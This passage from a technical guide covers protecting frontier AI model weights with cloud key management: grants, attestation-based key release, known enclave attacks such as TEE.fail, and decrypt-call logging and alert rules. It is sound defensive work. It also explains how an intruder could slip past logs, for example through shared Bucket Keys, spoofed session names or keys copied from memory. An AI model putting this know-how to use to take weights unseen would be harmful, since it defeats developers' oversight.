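The two labels limit the role to one release. The last condition requires the request to arrive through a particular VPC endpoint, which is a private connection from the developer's network to the KMS. If someone copies the role's credentials from a log file to a laptop at home, the KMS refuses the laptop's request. An intruder on any machine that can reach the endpoint still meets this condition.

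Temporary credentials limit how long a stolen copy works, but AWS keeps supplying fresh ones to a machine for as long as it runs under the role. The developer can instead give the right to decrypt to a small loading program, not to the server's permanent role. The loader assumes heron-server for 15 minutes, decrypts the weights and exits. The program that answers users then runs under an identity with no permission on the key. An intruder who takes over that program can read the weights in its memory, but can't use its credentials to decrypt the next release. This works only if the serving identity can't assume the loader's role.

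For evaluation and fine-tuning, a grant is usually a better fit than a permanent statement. The scheduler that starts the jobs could create one like this:

```
{
  "Name": "eval-4417",
  "KeyId": "arn:aws:kms:us-west-2:111122223333:key/EXAMPLE",
  "GranteePrincipal":
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/eval-server",
  "RetiringPrincipal":
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/eval-scheduler",
  "Operations": ["Decrypt"],
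  "Constraints": {"EncryptionContextSubset": {
    "model": "heron-1t",
    "run": "run-07",
    "step": "18200"
  }}
}
```

The grant lets eval-server decrypt only the checkpoint from step 18200. The scheduler is the grant's "retiring principal", meaning it may end the grant once the job has loaded the weights. The grant limits eval-server's access only if the key policy doesn't give the server's role broader permission.

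AWS grants have no expiry date. If the scheduler crashes before retiring a grant, the grant stays in force until someone revokes it. A daily program should list the grants on each checkpoint key and revoke any whose job has finished. Ending a grant doesn't take back data keys that the reader has already received.

The right to create grants is powerful, so the developer should allow the scheduler to grant only Decrypt, and only to eval-server. If an organisation-wide rule reserves grants for the policy pipeline, as in the earlier example, the scheduler needs an exception.

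### Bedrock's long-lived and short-lived grants

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, lets customers fine-tune a model and have AWS store the result. By default, AWS encrypts it with a key that the customer can't view or audit, but the customer can supply a KMS key instead. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes two kinds of grant on that key.

Bedrock creates a primary grant when the customer starts the job that produces the model. This grant lets Bedrock generate data keys, decrypt them, look up the KMS key's details and create further grants. Bedrock retires the grant when the customer deletes the model.

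For each background task, such as copying the model or setting up reserved serving capacity, Bedrock uses the primary grant to create a secondary one with fewer permissions. A secondary grant can't create more grants, and Bedrock retires it as soon as the task ends. An intruder who took over the part of Bedrock that copies models would therefore lose the grant's permissions when the copy finished.

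The people and programs that use the model also need permission on the key. AWS recommends separate key policy statements for roles that fine-tune a model and roles that only send it requests. A fine-tuning role gets four operations, including the right to create grants, while a requesting role gets only Decrypt. Both can use the key only through Bedrock. Bedrock decrypts the weights itself and never gives them to the requesting role. It also stores a small ciphertext beside the model and checks whether the requesting role can decrypt it, so a role without permission on the key can't use the model.

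A developer that runs its own servers can copy Bedrock's approach by giving one well-guarded scheduler a standing right to decrypt and each job a narrow, temporary one. The standing right remains the weak point. Bedrock can decrypt a custom model at any time while the primary grant is active. The customer can stop this by revoking the grant or changing the key policy, but either step makes the model unusable.

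### What a role can't prove

All of these limits depend on a role, and a role-based rule allows anyone who holds the role's credentials. An intruder on one inference server can run a ten-line script that calls Decrypt with the server's credentials, network address and correct labels, and the KMS will return the data key for all 2 TB. An engineer who is allowed to start a machine under the heron-server role can run the same script.

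To exclude such programs, the KMS needs evidence about the software making the request, which attestation provides. The hardware measures the software by hashing it as the machine starts, and signs the measurement with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. Any change to the software changes the measurement.

The measured software has to run where other programs can't interfere with it, or an intruder could wait until the approved loader had the key and then read it from memory. Processor makers call such a place a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The operating system outside it can't read its memory, and debugging tools don't work on it. Some enclaves hold a single program, while others, called confidential virtual machines, hold an entire operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main processor features for building confidential virtual machines.

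### Releasing a key to approved software

In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an inference server fetches encrypted weights from ordinary storage and proves what it is running before it gets the key. With a fresh challenge added, the exchange goes like this:

1. The server starts the approved software in an enclave. The hardware records the measurement.
2. The server asks the KMS for a challenge, a random number that the KMS will accept only once.
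3. Inside the enclave, the software creates a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurement, the challenge and the temporary public key.
5. The server sends this document to the KMS with the encrypted data key.
6. The KMS checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that nobody has revoked the certificates and that the challenge is the one it just issued. It then checks that the measurement is on the approved list and that debugging is off.
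7. The KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it.
8. The enclave decrypts the data key and uses it to open the weights.

The challenge prevents an intruder from reusing an old document, such as one from a server that has since changed its software. The temporary key pair protects the reply, so a program that intercepts the reply, or forwards another server's document as its own, receives a data key it can't read. In the example above, the intruder's script would fail at step 6 because it matches no approved measurement.

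This rule should supplement the role and network conditions, so that the KMS allows decryption only by approved software running under an approved role on an approved network.

### What the approved list can miss

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* states, "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." If the approved serving program has a command that saves the weights to a file, an intruder who can send that command gets the weights from a fully attested server.

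Someone has to read the code before approving it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party with something to lose audit the source. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which independent people compile the same source and get identical files. Without this check, an intruder in the build system could add an export function that no reviewer sees.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, is taking a similar approach to protect its customers' data. Its Model Vault product uses confidential computing to hide prompts from Cohere itself. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the company plans to publish the full serving stack so that auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data. An auditor of a server that holds model weights would look for much the same faults.

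Frequent updates make this review a lot of work. A team that ships new serving software twice a week produces 104 measurements a year, and each one needs an audit and a policy change. During a gradual rollout, both the old and the new version must be on the list. If approvals take too long, the team will be tempted to approve versions before auditing them, and a version's presence on the list will then be weak evidence that anyone has reviewed it.

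Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a generic loader that contains no secrets, works with many models and rarely changes. That would help, but the software that runs the model on the GPU also handles plaintext weights, and developers update it often to make it faster. This software has to run inside the enclave, so the measurement has to include it.

Another option is to approve a signing key instead of individual measurements. The KMS then accepts any software that the build system has signed, so updates need no policy change. However, whoever controls the build system decides which software can decrypt the weights.

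Old versions of the serving software are a particular danger under either scheme. If one has a known flaw and its measurement is still on the list, an intruder can start that version, exploit the flaw and obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The pipeline that adds a measurement should therefore remove the previous one as soon as the rollout ends, and a signing scheme needs a minimum version number.

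Evaluation servers and fine-tuning jobs are harder to fit into this system because research code can change several times a day, and much of its purpose is to let people experiment with the weights. Attestation seems most useful for inference servers, which are numerous and exposed but run the same software for days or weeks. For research jobs, a narrow grant and human approval are probably more realistic.

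### What AWS, Google Cloud and Azure offer

All three large clouds can make decryption depend on attestation, but they release different things to the server.

On AWS, the KMS checks the evidence itself. The server includes an attestation document in its Decrypt call, and a condition in the key policy compares the measurement with an approved value. If they match, the KMS returns the data key encrypted to the public key in the document. AWS built this for Nitro Enclaves, which are small isolated machines carved out of a larger one and have no access to GPUs. In 2025, AWS extended attestation to whole virtual machines, including those with GPUs.

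In Google's Confidential Space, an attestation service checks the evidence and issues a token that describes the software. If the token meets the developer's conditions, Google Cloud's access system accepts it in place of a role's credentials, and the KMS treats the caller like any other authorised reader. The KMS returns the data key in plaintext inside the encrypted connection. The key's secrecy therefore depends on the software keeping the access token and the connection inside the enclave, since anyone who obtained that token could make the same call.

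Azure calls its version Secure Key Release. Azure's attestation service also issues a token, and Key Vault checks it against the release policy attached to the key. If the token satisfies the policy, Key Vault sends out the KMS key itself, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. Normally, the KMS key never leaves the service. A server that holds the key can unwrap every data key under it without calling Key Vault again, so a developer using Azure should create a separate releasable key for each release of the weights.

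| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the evidence | The KMS | An attestation service, whose token the access system accepts | An attestation service, whose token Key Vault checks |
| What the server receives | One data key, encrypted to the enclave | One data key, over an encrypted connection | The KMS key, encrypted to the enclave |
| GPU support in 2025 | Whole virtual machines, but not Nitro Enclaves | Confidential virtual machines with one Nvidia H100 | Confidential virtual machines with one Nvidia H100 |

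GPU support matters because the processor's enclave does not cover the GPUs. An inference server has to move the weights to its GPUs, and without further measures they leave the enclave in plaintext.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use a GPU with an enclave. In the first, the GPU has its own protected mode, so it can exchange encrypted data with the enclave and produce its own attestation. Nvidia's H100 was an early example. In the second, the developer treats the whole virtual machine as the enclave and attaches an ordinary GPU to it. They warn that this second design isn't fully secure, because data travels to the GPU unencrypted and a whole operating system gives an intruder more to attack.

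A single H100 has 80 to 94 GB of memory, so the 2 TB of weights in the running example would need more than 20 of them. The one-GPU machines of 2025 were therefore useful only for much smaller models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs in which the hardware also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A remote party checks the processor's and the GPUs' evidence together before trusting the server.

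A server with eight 192 GB Blackwell GPUs has about 1.5 TB of GPU memory. The example model would fit on one such server only if the developer compressed its weights, for instance to 8 bits per parameter. Otherwise it needs two servers, and the network between them needs its own encryption. The developer should also check whether the cloud's key rule verifies the GPUs' attestation evidence. If the rule covers only the processor, the approved loader has to verify the GPUs itself before sending them any weights.

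*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, reports a modest slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

### Keeping the key from the cloud account's administrators

An administrator who can edit the key policy can remove an attestation condition as easily as any other. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy, since it operates the KMS.

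Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key management service (KMS). The cloud's own KMS is the most convenient. A KMS that the developer builds and runs on its own machines removes the cloud administrator's power over the policy, but the developer must then protect the keys and verify attestation documents correctly, and both are easy to get wrong. The KMS can also run inside an enclave, so that the key never exists outside protected memory. According to their paper, RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models effectively require this third option.

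An enclave often has no permanent storage, so a key service running inside one may hold the only copy of a key in memory. A power failure would then make the exported weights unreadable. The developer could export them again from a training checkpoint, but if the checkpoints were encrypted the same way, it would need a safe backup of their key.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load weights. This is practical for a model on ten servers, but much less practical for one whose servers restart all day. Their paper is a design study and includes no tests of a working system.

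In *SeSeMI*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built and measured a system that runs models on serverless computing, where the cloud starts a machine when a request arrives and removes it later. A component called KeyService runs permanently in an Intel enclave and holds the decryption keys. Each entry in its access list combines a model, the measurement of the software that may run it, and a user who may send it requests. When a new inference enclave starts, it and KeyService attest to each other, and KeyService releases the keys only if the list has a matching entry.

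The model's owner protects each change to the list with their own long-term key, so a cloud administrator can't add a name by editing a policy. KeyService adds only 860 lines of code, excluding libraries, to the software that users have to trust, so a thorough review is feasible.

Hu and colleagues tested three image-recognition models of 17 to 170 MB on Intel processors without GPUs. When the models ran on the TVM framework, starting the enclave and fetching the keys accounted for over 60 percent of the time a new machine took to answer its first request. For the smallest model, a machine that already had everything loaded answered up to 21 times faster than a new one.

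These ratios are a poor guide to the delay for large language models. The smallest model took about 66 milliseconds per request on a ready machine, so a start 21 times slower takes about 1.4 seconds. An inference server in the running example needs at least 160 seconds just to download its weights, so even several seconds of attestation would hardly be noticeable.

The researchers also tried a stricter mode, in which the enclave handles one request at a time, fetches the keys afresh and clears its working memory afterwards:

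| Model | Normal mode | Stricter mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet (17 MB) | 66 ms | 268 ms | 202 ms |
| DenseNet (44 MB) | 389 ms | 588 ms | 199 ms |
| ResNet (170 MB) | 983 ms | 1,265 ms | 282 ms |

The smallest model became four times slower, but the added time was similar for all three. For a language model that takes ten seconds to write an answer, an extra 0.2 or 0.3 seconds would be tolerable. Being unable to process many requests at once would be a much bigger problem, because large inference servers depend on doing so to use their GPUs efficiently.

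Hu and colleagues assumed that the enclave's code had no vulnerabilities, and they left out physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces). Their results support the claim that attested key release can be fast enough, but Hu and colleagues didn't test whether it stops a capable thief.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The designs so far assume that the developer controls or rents the servers. Some customers want to run a frontier model on their own machines, for instance because a government requires its data to stay in the country. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard for this case. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a preview for developers.

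The standard centres on the Weight Custody Manifest, a file that accompanies the encrypted weights. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence a server must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key service, both sign it. The key exchange closely follows the eight steps above, with GPU evidence added if the manifest requires it.

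The manifest also requires the server to renew its permission at set intervals. A server that misses a renewal must stop serving and erase its key. A developer could use this to withdraw a model from a customer who breaks the contract. Enforcement depends on the approved software, though, and the Agentic AI Foundation article concedes that a status change in a Python program doesn't prove the key has been erased from memory.

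OPAQUE reports running the standard's exchange on an Nvidia H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. It also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. If accurate, the runs show that the exchange works on real hardware, and the matching builds show that outsiders can check whether the published program matches its source, but neither shows that the exchange withstands an attack.

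The public test suite involves no such hardware. Its 91 cases all pass, but they use synthetic evidence with made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPUs. The example program runs the key service and the server as a single ordinary process with a placeholder key. In one run, it released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. A developer can use the suite to find errors in the decision logic but still has to test the actual machines separately.

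OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the standard, since wider use of confidential computing would bring it customers. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, wrote the Agentic AI Foundation article, so that account isn't independent either. To their credit, Siddique calls the suite a self-test rather than a certification, and OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks.

### When attestation is forged

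Every design in this section relies on the hardware's signature, which researchers have undermined several times since 2025. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server, they extracted the keys that sign attestations on Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such a key can make any program look like approved software in a genuine enclave. The KMS would then send the data key to a machine on which the attacker can read everything. The attack also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation.

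Neither company plans to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are outside what the technology is meant to prevent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that chip makers gave up some physical protection to get low overhead and terabytes of protected memory. The cloud provider therefore has to keep attackers away from the machines.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described a different physical attack. After brief access to an Intel server, an attacker can give their own virtual machine the measurement of an approved one, and the processor signs the false report. *Mior* (September 2026) showed that someone who controls the host software on an AMD server can forge attestation reports or read a protected machine's memory directly, without physical access.

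Another weakness is that attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection, verifies the server's software but not its location. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

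This matters for key release because an approved measurement is the same on every machine that runs the approved software. A thief could buy a server of the right model, install that software and attack the server in their own building. Attestation evidence can identify the individual processor, so a developer that owns its servers can record each server's processor when it arrives and refuse all others. An attestation key extracted from any other machine is then useless, and the thief has to get access to one of the developer's servers. The role and network conditions also help, because a forged attestation doesn't satisfy them.

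Despite those limits, attestation is still useful against an intruder who has stolen a server's credentials over the internet but has no access to the host or the building. It offers much less protection against a cloud provider's staff, and the least against a customer who runs the model on their own premises. The Weight Custody Manifest is meant to restrain that customer, but the customer has unlimited physical access to the hardware. A developer that sends its most valuable weights to such a customer should assume that a well-equipped customer could extract them, and should rely on the contract and its trust in the customer at least as much as on the manifest.

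## Logging and reviewing every decrypt call

Key policies, grants and attestation limit who can decrypt a checkpoint, but an intruder who has taken over an approved reader may pass every check. The KMS can record the intruder's calls along with the legitimate ones, and a reviewer may notice the difference. How likely that is depends on which logs the developer turned on, how many files share a data key, and whether each job runs under its own name.

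### One Decrypt call on AWS

AWS records calls in a service named CloudTrail. Suppose evaluation job 4417 opens the checkpoint from step 18200, using the grant shown earlier. With client-side encryption, each of the 4,096 shards produces an entry like this one, which follows the format in AWS's *Decrypt* but leaves out some fields:

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-01T03:12:45Z",
  "eventSource": "kms.amazonaws.com",
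  "eventName": "Decrypt",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:
            assumed-role/eval-server/eval-4417",
    "sessionContext": {"attributes": {
      "creationDate": "2026-12-01T03:12:31Z"
    }}
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "10.20.4.17",
  "vpcEndpointId": "vpce-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890",
  "requestParameters": {
    "encryptionContext": {
      "model": "heron-1t",
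      "run": "run-07",
      "step": "18200",
      "shard": "0912"
    }
  },
  "responseElements": null,
  "resources": [{
    "type": "AWS::KMS::Key",
    "ARN": "arn:aws:kms:us-west-2:111122223333:key/EXAMPLE"
  }],
  "tlsDetails": {"keyExchange": "X25519MLKEM768"}
}
```

- **Role and session name.** The "arn" line ends with the role, eval-server, and then the session name, eval-4417. The scheduler chose that name when it obtained temporary credentials for the job. "creationDate" is the time AWS issued them, here 14 seconds before the call.
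- **Calling service.** According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, a field named "invokedBy" appears only when an AWS service makes the request. It's missing here because the job called the KMS itself.
- **Source address.** The job's machine has the private address 10.20.4.17, and its request came through the VPC endpoint that the developer set up for the KMS.
- **Key.** "resources" identifies the KMS key. Some entries also give the key under "requestParameters", but AWS's sample of a read through S3 doesn't, so a search should use "resources".
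- **Encryption context.** The labels identify the shard by model, run, step and number.
- **Result.** A successful entry has no error field. "responseElements" is null whether or not the call succeeded, so it's no help.

The log entry for a failed call also includes an error code and a message. In the earlier example of eval-reader and a shard from run-08, the true labels produce AccessDenied, while run-07 labels produce an invalid ciphertext error. The second error deserves more attention because a working program rarely gets its labels wrong.

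The last line shows how the program and the KMS agreed on a session key. X25519MLKEM768 combines an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM, so a reviewer can use this field to find programs that still lack the post-quantum option recommended above.

AWS's sample log entry for a file decrypted by S3 still shows the role, and the encryption context contains the object's full name, but the source address, calling service and user agent all read "AWS Internal". The reviewer can see which role opened which file but not which machine sent the request.

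### Google Cloud, Azure and the logs that are off by default

Google Cloud and Azure record similar information under other names:

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Decrypt | Decrypt | KeyUnwrap |
| Caller | Role and session name | Account, usually a service account | User or application ID |
| Origin | IP address and VPC endpoint | IP address | IP address and type of network |
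| Labels | Encryption context | Context from the caller, if supplied | None, but the caller may send a correlation ID |
| Result | Error code if the call failed | Status | Result type and HTTP status |
| Recorded by default | Yes | No | No |

The last row matters most because a developer who creates a key on Google Cloud or Azure and changes nothing else has no record of who used it to decrypt checkpoints. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes Decrypt as a method that reads data, which puts it in the Data Access logs. Those logs are off by default for everything except some BigQuery services, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. Microsoft says it doesn't collect Azure's equivalent, called "resource logs", until the customer creates a diagnostic setting.

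Google logs changes to a key's access policy, and the developer can't turn this off. If decrypt calls aren't logged too, the developer might see an intruder gain permission to decrypt but not see them use it.

Microsoft lists a column in Azure's log for the role assignment that granted or denied access, and a standard AWS entry has no equivalent field. If someone gained access through a forgotten role on the whole subscription, the reviewer can see that without checking every policy.

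AWS records KMS calls by default, but according to AWS's *Logging data events*, it records reads of individual objects only if the customer requests this and pays for it. CloudTrail keeps its free record, called Event history, for only 90 days. To keep entries longer, the developer has to set up a "trail", which copies them to a bucket.

### What an entry leaves out

AWS omits both the ciphertext and the plaintext from the log entry. This is necessary because a log containing data keys would expose them to anyone who can read it. As a result, the entry for a data key that decrypts one 3.4 GB shard looks just like the entry for one that decrypts the whole 2 TB release.

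The entry doesn't show whether the job downloaded the file, how many bytes it read, or where the plaintext went afterwards. It also doesn't identify the person who submitted the job. "eval-4417" is a job number, and only the scheduler's records connect it to an engineer.

Object-level storage logs recover some of this. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* describes entries that record the caller, the source address, the object and, for some downloads, the number of bytes sent. They cost $0.10 per 100,000 events. On Google Cloud and Azure, storage logs matter even more when the storage service does the decrypting, because the KMS entry then identifies only the service's own account, and only the storage log can show who read the object.

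Comparing the KMS log with the storage log can also reveal activity that neither shows alone. An identity that makes many Decrypt calls but downloads no files may be collecting data keys for later, as in the 190 MB theft described earlier. The restore service also does this legitimately, but the workers' downloads should follow within minutes. An identity that downloads shards without calling Decrypt could be the backup service, a program that kept its data keys, or a thief storing ciphertext until they can get the keys.

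Neither log records what happens to the weights after they reach the reader's machine. The developer has to monitor network traffic to learn whether 2 TB was then sent off-site.

### Tying a call to a job

The encryption context can't include the reader's job number, because a reader must supply exactly the labels the writer set. A reviewer therefore uses the labels to see what was opened and the session name to see which job opened it, for example that job eval-4417 opened shard 912 of step 18200.

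Each job needs its own session so that the log shows which job made each decrypt call. If 40 evaluation jobs share one set of credentials named "eval", the log shows all their calls under that name. The scheduler should request fresh credentials for each job and put the job number in the session name. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that an administrator can use a role's trust policy to require a certain session name, so a program that leaves it out can't assume the role.

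Session names are weak evidence because whoever assumes the role chooses the name. An intruder who can assume the eval-server role can also name their session eval-4417, and someone who steals a running job's credentials gets the genuine session name with them. The reviewer should therefore check the name against the scheduler's record of when job 4417 ran and on which machine.

AWS has a second field, called source identity, that can hold the name of the person who started the job. Unlike a session name, it carries over when the session assumes other roles, and nobody can change it once it's set. The scheduler could set it to the engineer's user name when it requests the job's credentials. This works only if the scheduler has no source identity of its own, because that value would carry over to every job.

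AWS doesn't check that the source identity is true, so the field is only as reliable as the scheduler that fills it in. CloudTrail also doesn't record source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a user, so it may be missing from the KMS entries for reads through S3.

Reads of a checkpoint on an encrypted disk are harder to trace. In AWS's example, the session name in the Decrypt entry is the ID of the virtual machine that mounted the disk. The reviewer can see which machine could read the checkpoint from then on, but later reads produce no KMS entries.

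On Azure, the caller can attach a correlation ID to a request. A program that loads a checkpoint could put its job number there, but an intruder could copy that number.

### How many calls the running example makes

The training job saves 4,096 shards an hour. With one data key per shard, this takes 4,096 × 24 = 98,304 GenerateDataKey calls a day. The earlier estimate was about two restarts a day, but a bad day might have eight, which would take 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 Decrypt calls. Suppose the exported weights run on 500 inference replicas, each loading a full copy of the model. If each of the model's 500 files has its own data key, restarting the whole fleet takes 500 × 500 = 250,000 Decrypt calls.

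| Event | One data key per file | One data key per checkpoint or release |
|---|---|---|
| A day of hourly saves | 98,304 GenerateDataKey | 24 GenerateDataKey |
| Eight restores | 32,768 Decrypt | 8 Decrypt |
| Restart of 500 replicas | 250,000 Decrypt | 500 Decrypt |

These numbers are small for a cloud service. At AWS's usual price of $0.03 per 10,000 calls, the saves and restores cost about 39 cents a day and the fleet restart costs 75 cents. The first copy of the log is free. A second copy, perhaps for a separate security team, costs $2.00 per 100,000 events, or about $157 for the saves and restores over the 60-day run. Cost is no reason to log less or to share data keys more widely.

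When each file has its own data key instead of sharing one, the log shows how far a reader got. An evaluation job that opens 300 of 4,096 shards and then crashes leaves 300 entries. An intruder who opens the same shards also leaves 300 entries, so the developer knows that the intruder didn't obtain keys to the rest through that session.

With one data key per release, a single entry in the KMS log means that the reader could decrypt all 2 TB, but the log doesn't show whether it did. However, the entries are easy to review, since a person could match 500 of them with 500 replica starts by eye.

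Total call counts are a poor way to detect theft in either design. An intruder who fetches the keys to the exported weights once adds 500 calls to 250,000, or one call to 500. Either way the increase is 0.2 percent, which would be indistinguishable from the normal variation caused by retries and crashed servers. Counting calls per session works much better, because each replica should make exactly 500 calls or one call when it starts, depending on the design. If a session makes twice as many, either the replica retried or something else used its credentials.

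Counting decrypt calls per session also does not detect an intruder who copies the data key from a replica's memory during a normal start, because the copying makes no extra call and adds no log entry.

### Bucket Keys and cached data keys

S3 Bucket Keys reduce the number of KMS calls by letting S3 reuse a short-lived key for the whole bucket. AWS states that without them, S3 calls the KMS for every request to an encrypted object. If the loading program fetches each 4 GB file in 64 MB pieces, it makes 63 requests per file. A fleet restart then produces 15.75 million log entries instead of 250,000, and the KMS calls cost about $47.

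Turning on Bucket Keys saves nearly all of that, but it also removes most of the KMS log entries. All 500 replicas use the same role, so S3 may treat them as a single requester. The fleet restart might leave only a handful of entries, each identifying the bucket but not the file. An intruder who downloads all the weights under that role during the same period might not appear in the KMS log.

A developer who has to keep Bucket Keys on can give each job a slightly different session policy. S3 then treats each job as a separate requester, so every job leaves at least one entry in the KMS log. The storage log is still the only record of which files each job read.

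Caching in the developer's own programs has much the same effect. Some client-side encryption libraries can hold a data key in memory and reuse it for several files. If each training worker kept its data key for a day, the 98,304 daily calls would drop to 4,096. However, a reader that decrypts one of those keys could open 24 of that worker's shards, and the log would contain only one Decrypt entry.

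The saving from caching in this example would be about 28 cents a day, which is a bad trade for a frontier model. The table shows what a reviewer could learn from the KMS log if the fleet of 500 replicas restarted under each design:

| Design | Entries | What an entry identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Client-side encryption, one data key per file | 250,000 | The replica's session and one file |
| Client-side encryption, one data key per release | 500 | The replica's session and the release |
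| S3 with a customer-managed key | At least 250,000 | The replica's session and one file |
| The same with Bucket Keys | Perhaps a handful | The role and the bucket |
| Google Cloud or Azure storage with a customer-managed key | Varies, and only if logging is on | The storage service's account |

With client-side encryption, one data key per release still seems best for exported weights, but one data key per shard is better for training checkpoints. The extra log entries cost almost nothing and show how much of a checkpoint an intruder could have decrypted.

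### Alert rules

Thalassa Cloud's *KMS audit logging*, a small provider's guide, recommends watching for unusual numbers of decrypts, callers outside the expected accounts, and repeated failures. For most businesses, "unusual" is a matter of guesswork. An AI developer has an advantage here, because programs open nearly all of its checkpoints and a scheduler knows when each one should run. The rules can be fairly exact:

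1. **No scheduled job.** A session decrypts a data key, but the scheduler has no matching job in its loading period. This is the most useful rule, since it catches both an engineer running a private script and an intruder using credentials after the real job has finished loading.
2. **Unexpected network.** The call didn't come through the approved VPC endpoint, or it came from a machine to which the scheduler hadn't assigned the job. For reads through S3, the rule has to use the storage log, because the KMS entry contains only "AWS Internal".
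3. **Old checkpoint.** The restore identity opens any step other than the latest without an approved request to go back. Evaluation jobs open old checkpoints all the time, so for them the rule should compare the step label with the step that the job was supposed to test.
4. **Decryption by a writer.** The ckpt-writer role has no permission to decrypt, so even one successful call means that someone changed a policy or created a grant. If the developer uses multipart uploads through S3, the writer does decrypt, and the rule should look for downloads by the writer instead.
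5. **Denied calls.** One denial usually means a misconfigured job. Denials for several models from the same session look more like someone trying doors.

The first rule takes only a short query. Suppose the security team loads the day's entries for its checkpoint keys into a table named kms_events, and the scheduler exports a table named jobs:

```
SELECT k.useridentity.arn AS session,
       k.sourceipaddress,
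       COUNT(*) AS calls
FROM kms_events k
LEFT JOIN jobs j
  ON k.useridentity.arn LIKE '%/' || j.job_id
 AND k.eventtime BETWEEN j.started AND j.load_deadline
WHERE k.eventname = 'Decrypt'
  AND j.job_id IS NULL
GROUP BY k.useridentity.arn, k.sourceipaddress
```

The query matches Decrypt calls to jobs that have the same name as the session and were still loading at the time of the call. It lists the unmatched calls, grouped by session and address. If an intruder stole the credentials of eval-4417 and used them an hour later, those calls would appear in the result even though the session name is genuine.

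Denied calls need more preparation than other calls, because AWS doesn't record them all in one place. If a role in one account tries to use a key in another, AWS records the refusal only in the caller's account. A developer who followed the earlier advice to keep keys in a separate account won't find the training roles' failed attempts in that account's logs, so the security team has to collect logs from every account. It still won't see refusals of callers from outside the company, because AWS records those in accounts the developer can't read.

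AWS's ordinary log also omits requests blocked by a VPC endpoint's own policy. AWS's *Logging network activity events* describes a separate, paid type of log entry that includes them, and suggests using it to detect outside credentials on the developer's network. These entries are off by default. According to Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity Events*, customers have been able to limit them to particular callers since July 2026, which keeps the volume down.

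The developer should also have an alert for silence. While run-07 is training, the log should gain 4,096 GenerateDataKey entries every hour. If the scheduler shows a healthy job but the entries stop, either the saves have failed or someone has interfered with the logging. (A training job that encrypts with a public key makes no such calls, so this check wouldn't work there.)

### False alarms and late entries

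Rules that examine one call at a time would produce too many false alarms. If a rule wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of calls, a fleet restart would set off 250 false alarms. If the rule examined calls grouped by session, the same error rate would produce, on average, one false alarm every two restarts.

Most false alarms will probably come from the scheduler's records rather than from the KMS. A job may retry under a new number, or an engineer may start a server by hand during an outage. A new group of machines may come online before anyone adds its addresses to the rule. Fixing each of these at the source is safer than exempting a role that often causes alarms, because an intruder can use an exempt role without being noticed.

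An alert should page someone, even at night, if ckpt-writer successfully decrypts anything or if anyone decrypts the exported weights with no matching job. An alert for a single denied call can be reviewed the next morning.

Even a perfect alert rule fires late because log entries take time to arrive. AWS typically delivers them within five minutes, and Microsoft promises Key Vault entries within ten. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, a thief can download a 2 TB checkpoint in 160 seconds, so the alert would arrive after the download had finished. At 10 gigabits per second, the download takes about 27 minutes, which leaves time to stop it if the on-call staff act quickly.

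The right response depends on where decryption happens. With server-side encryption on S3 and no Bucket Keys, disabling the KMS key stops the thief from reading any more files. With client-side encryption and one data key per release, the thief already has the only key they need, so the developer has to revoke the storage permission or cut the network connection instead.

Some entries arrive much later than usual. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes a field that marks entries delayed by network problems or a service outage. The security team should run each rule twice, once as entries arrive and again the next day over the complete record.

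### Keeping the logs away from key administrators

Someone who can add themselves to a key policy and also edit the logs can decrypt a checkpoint and erase the record of it. The logs and the keys therefore need different administrators.

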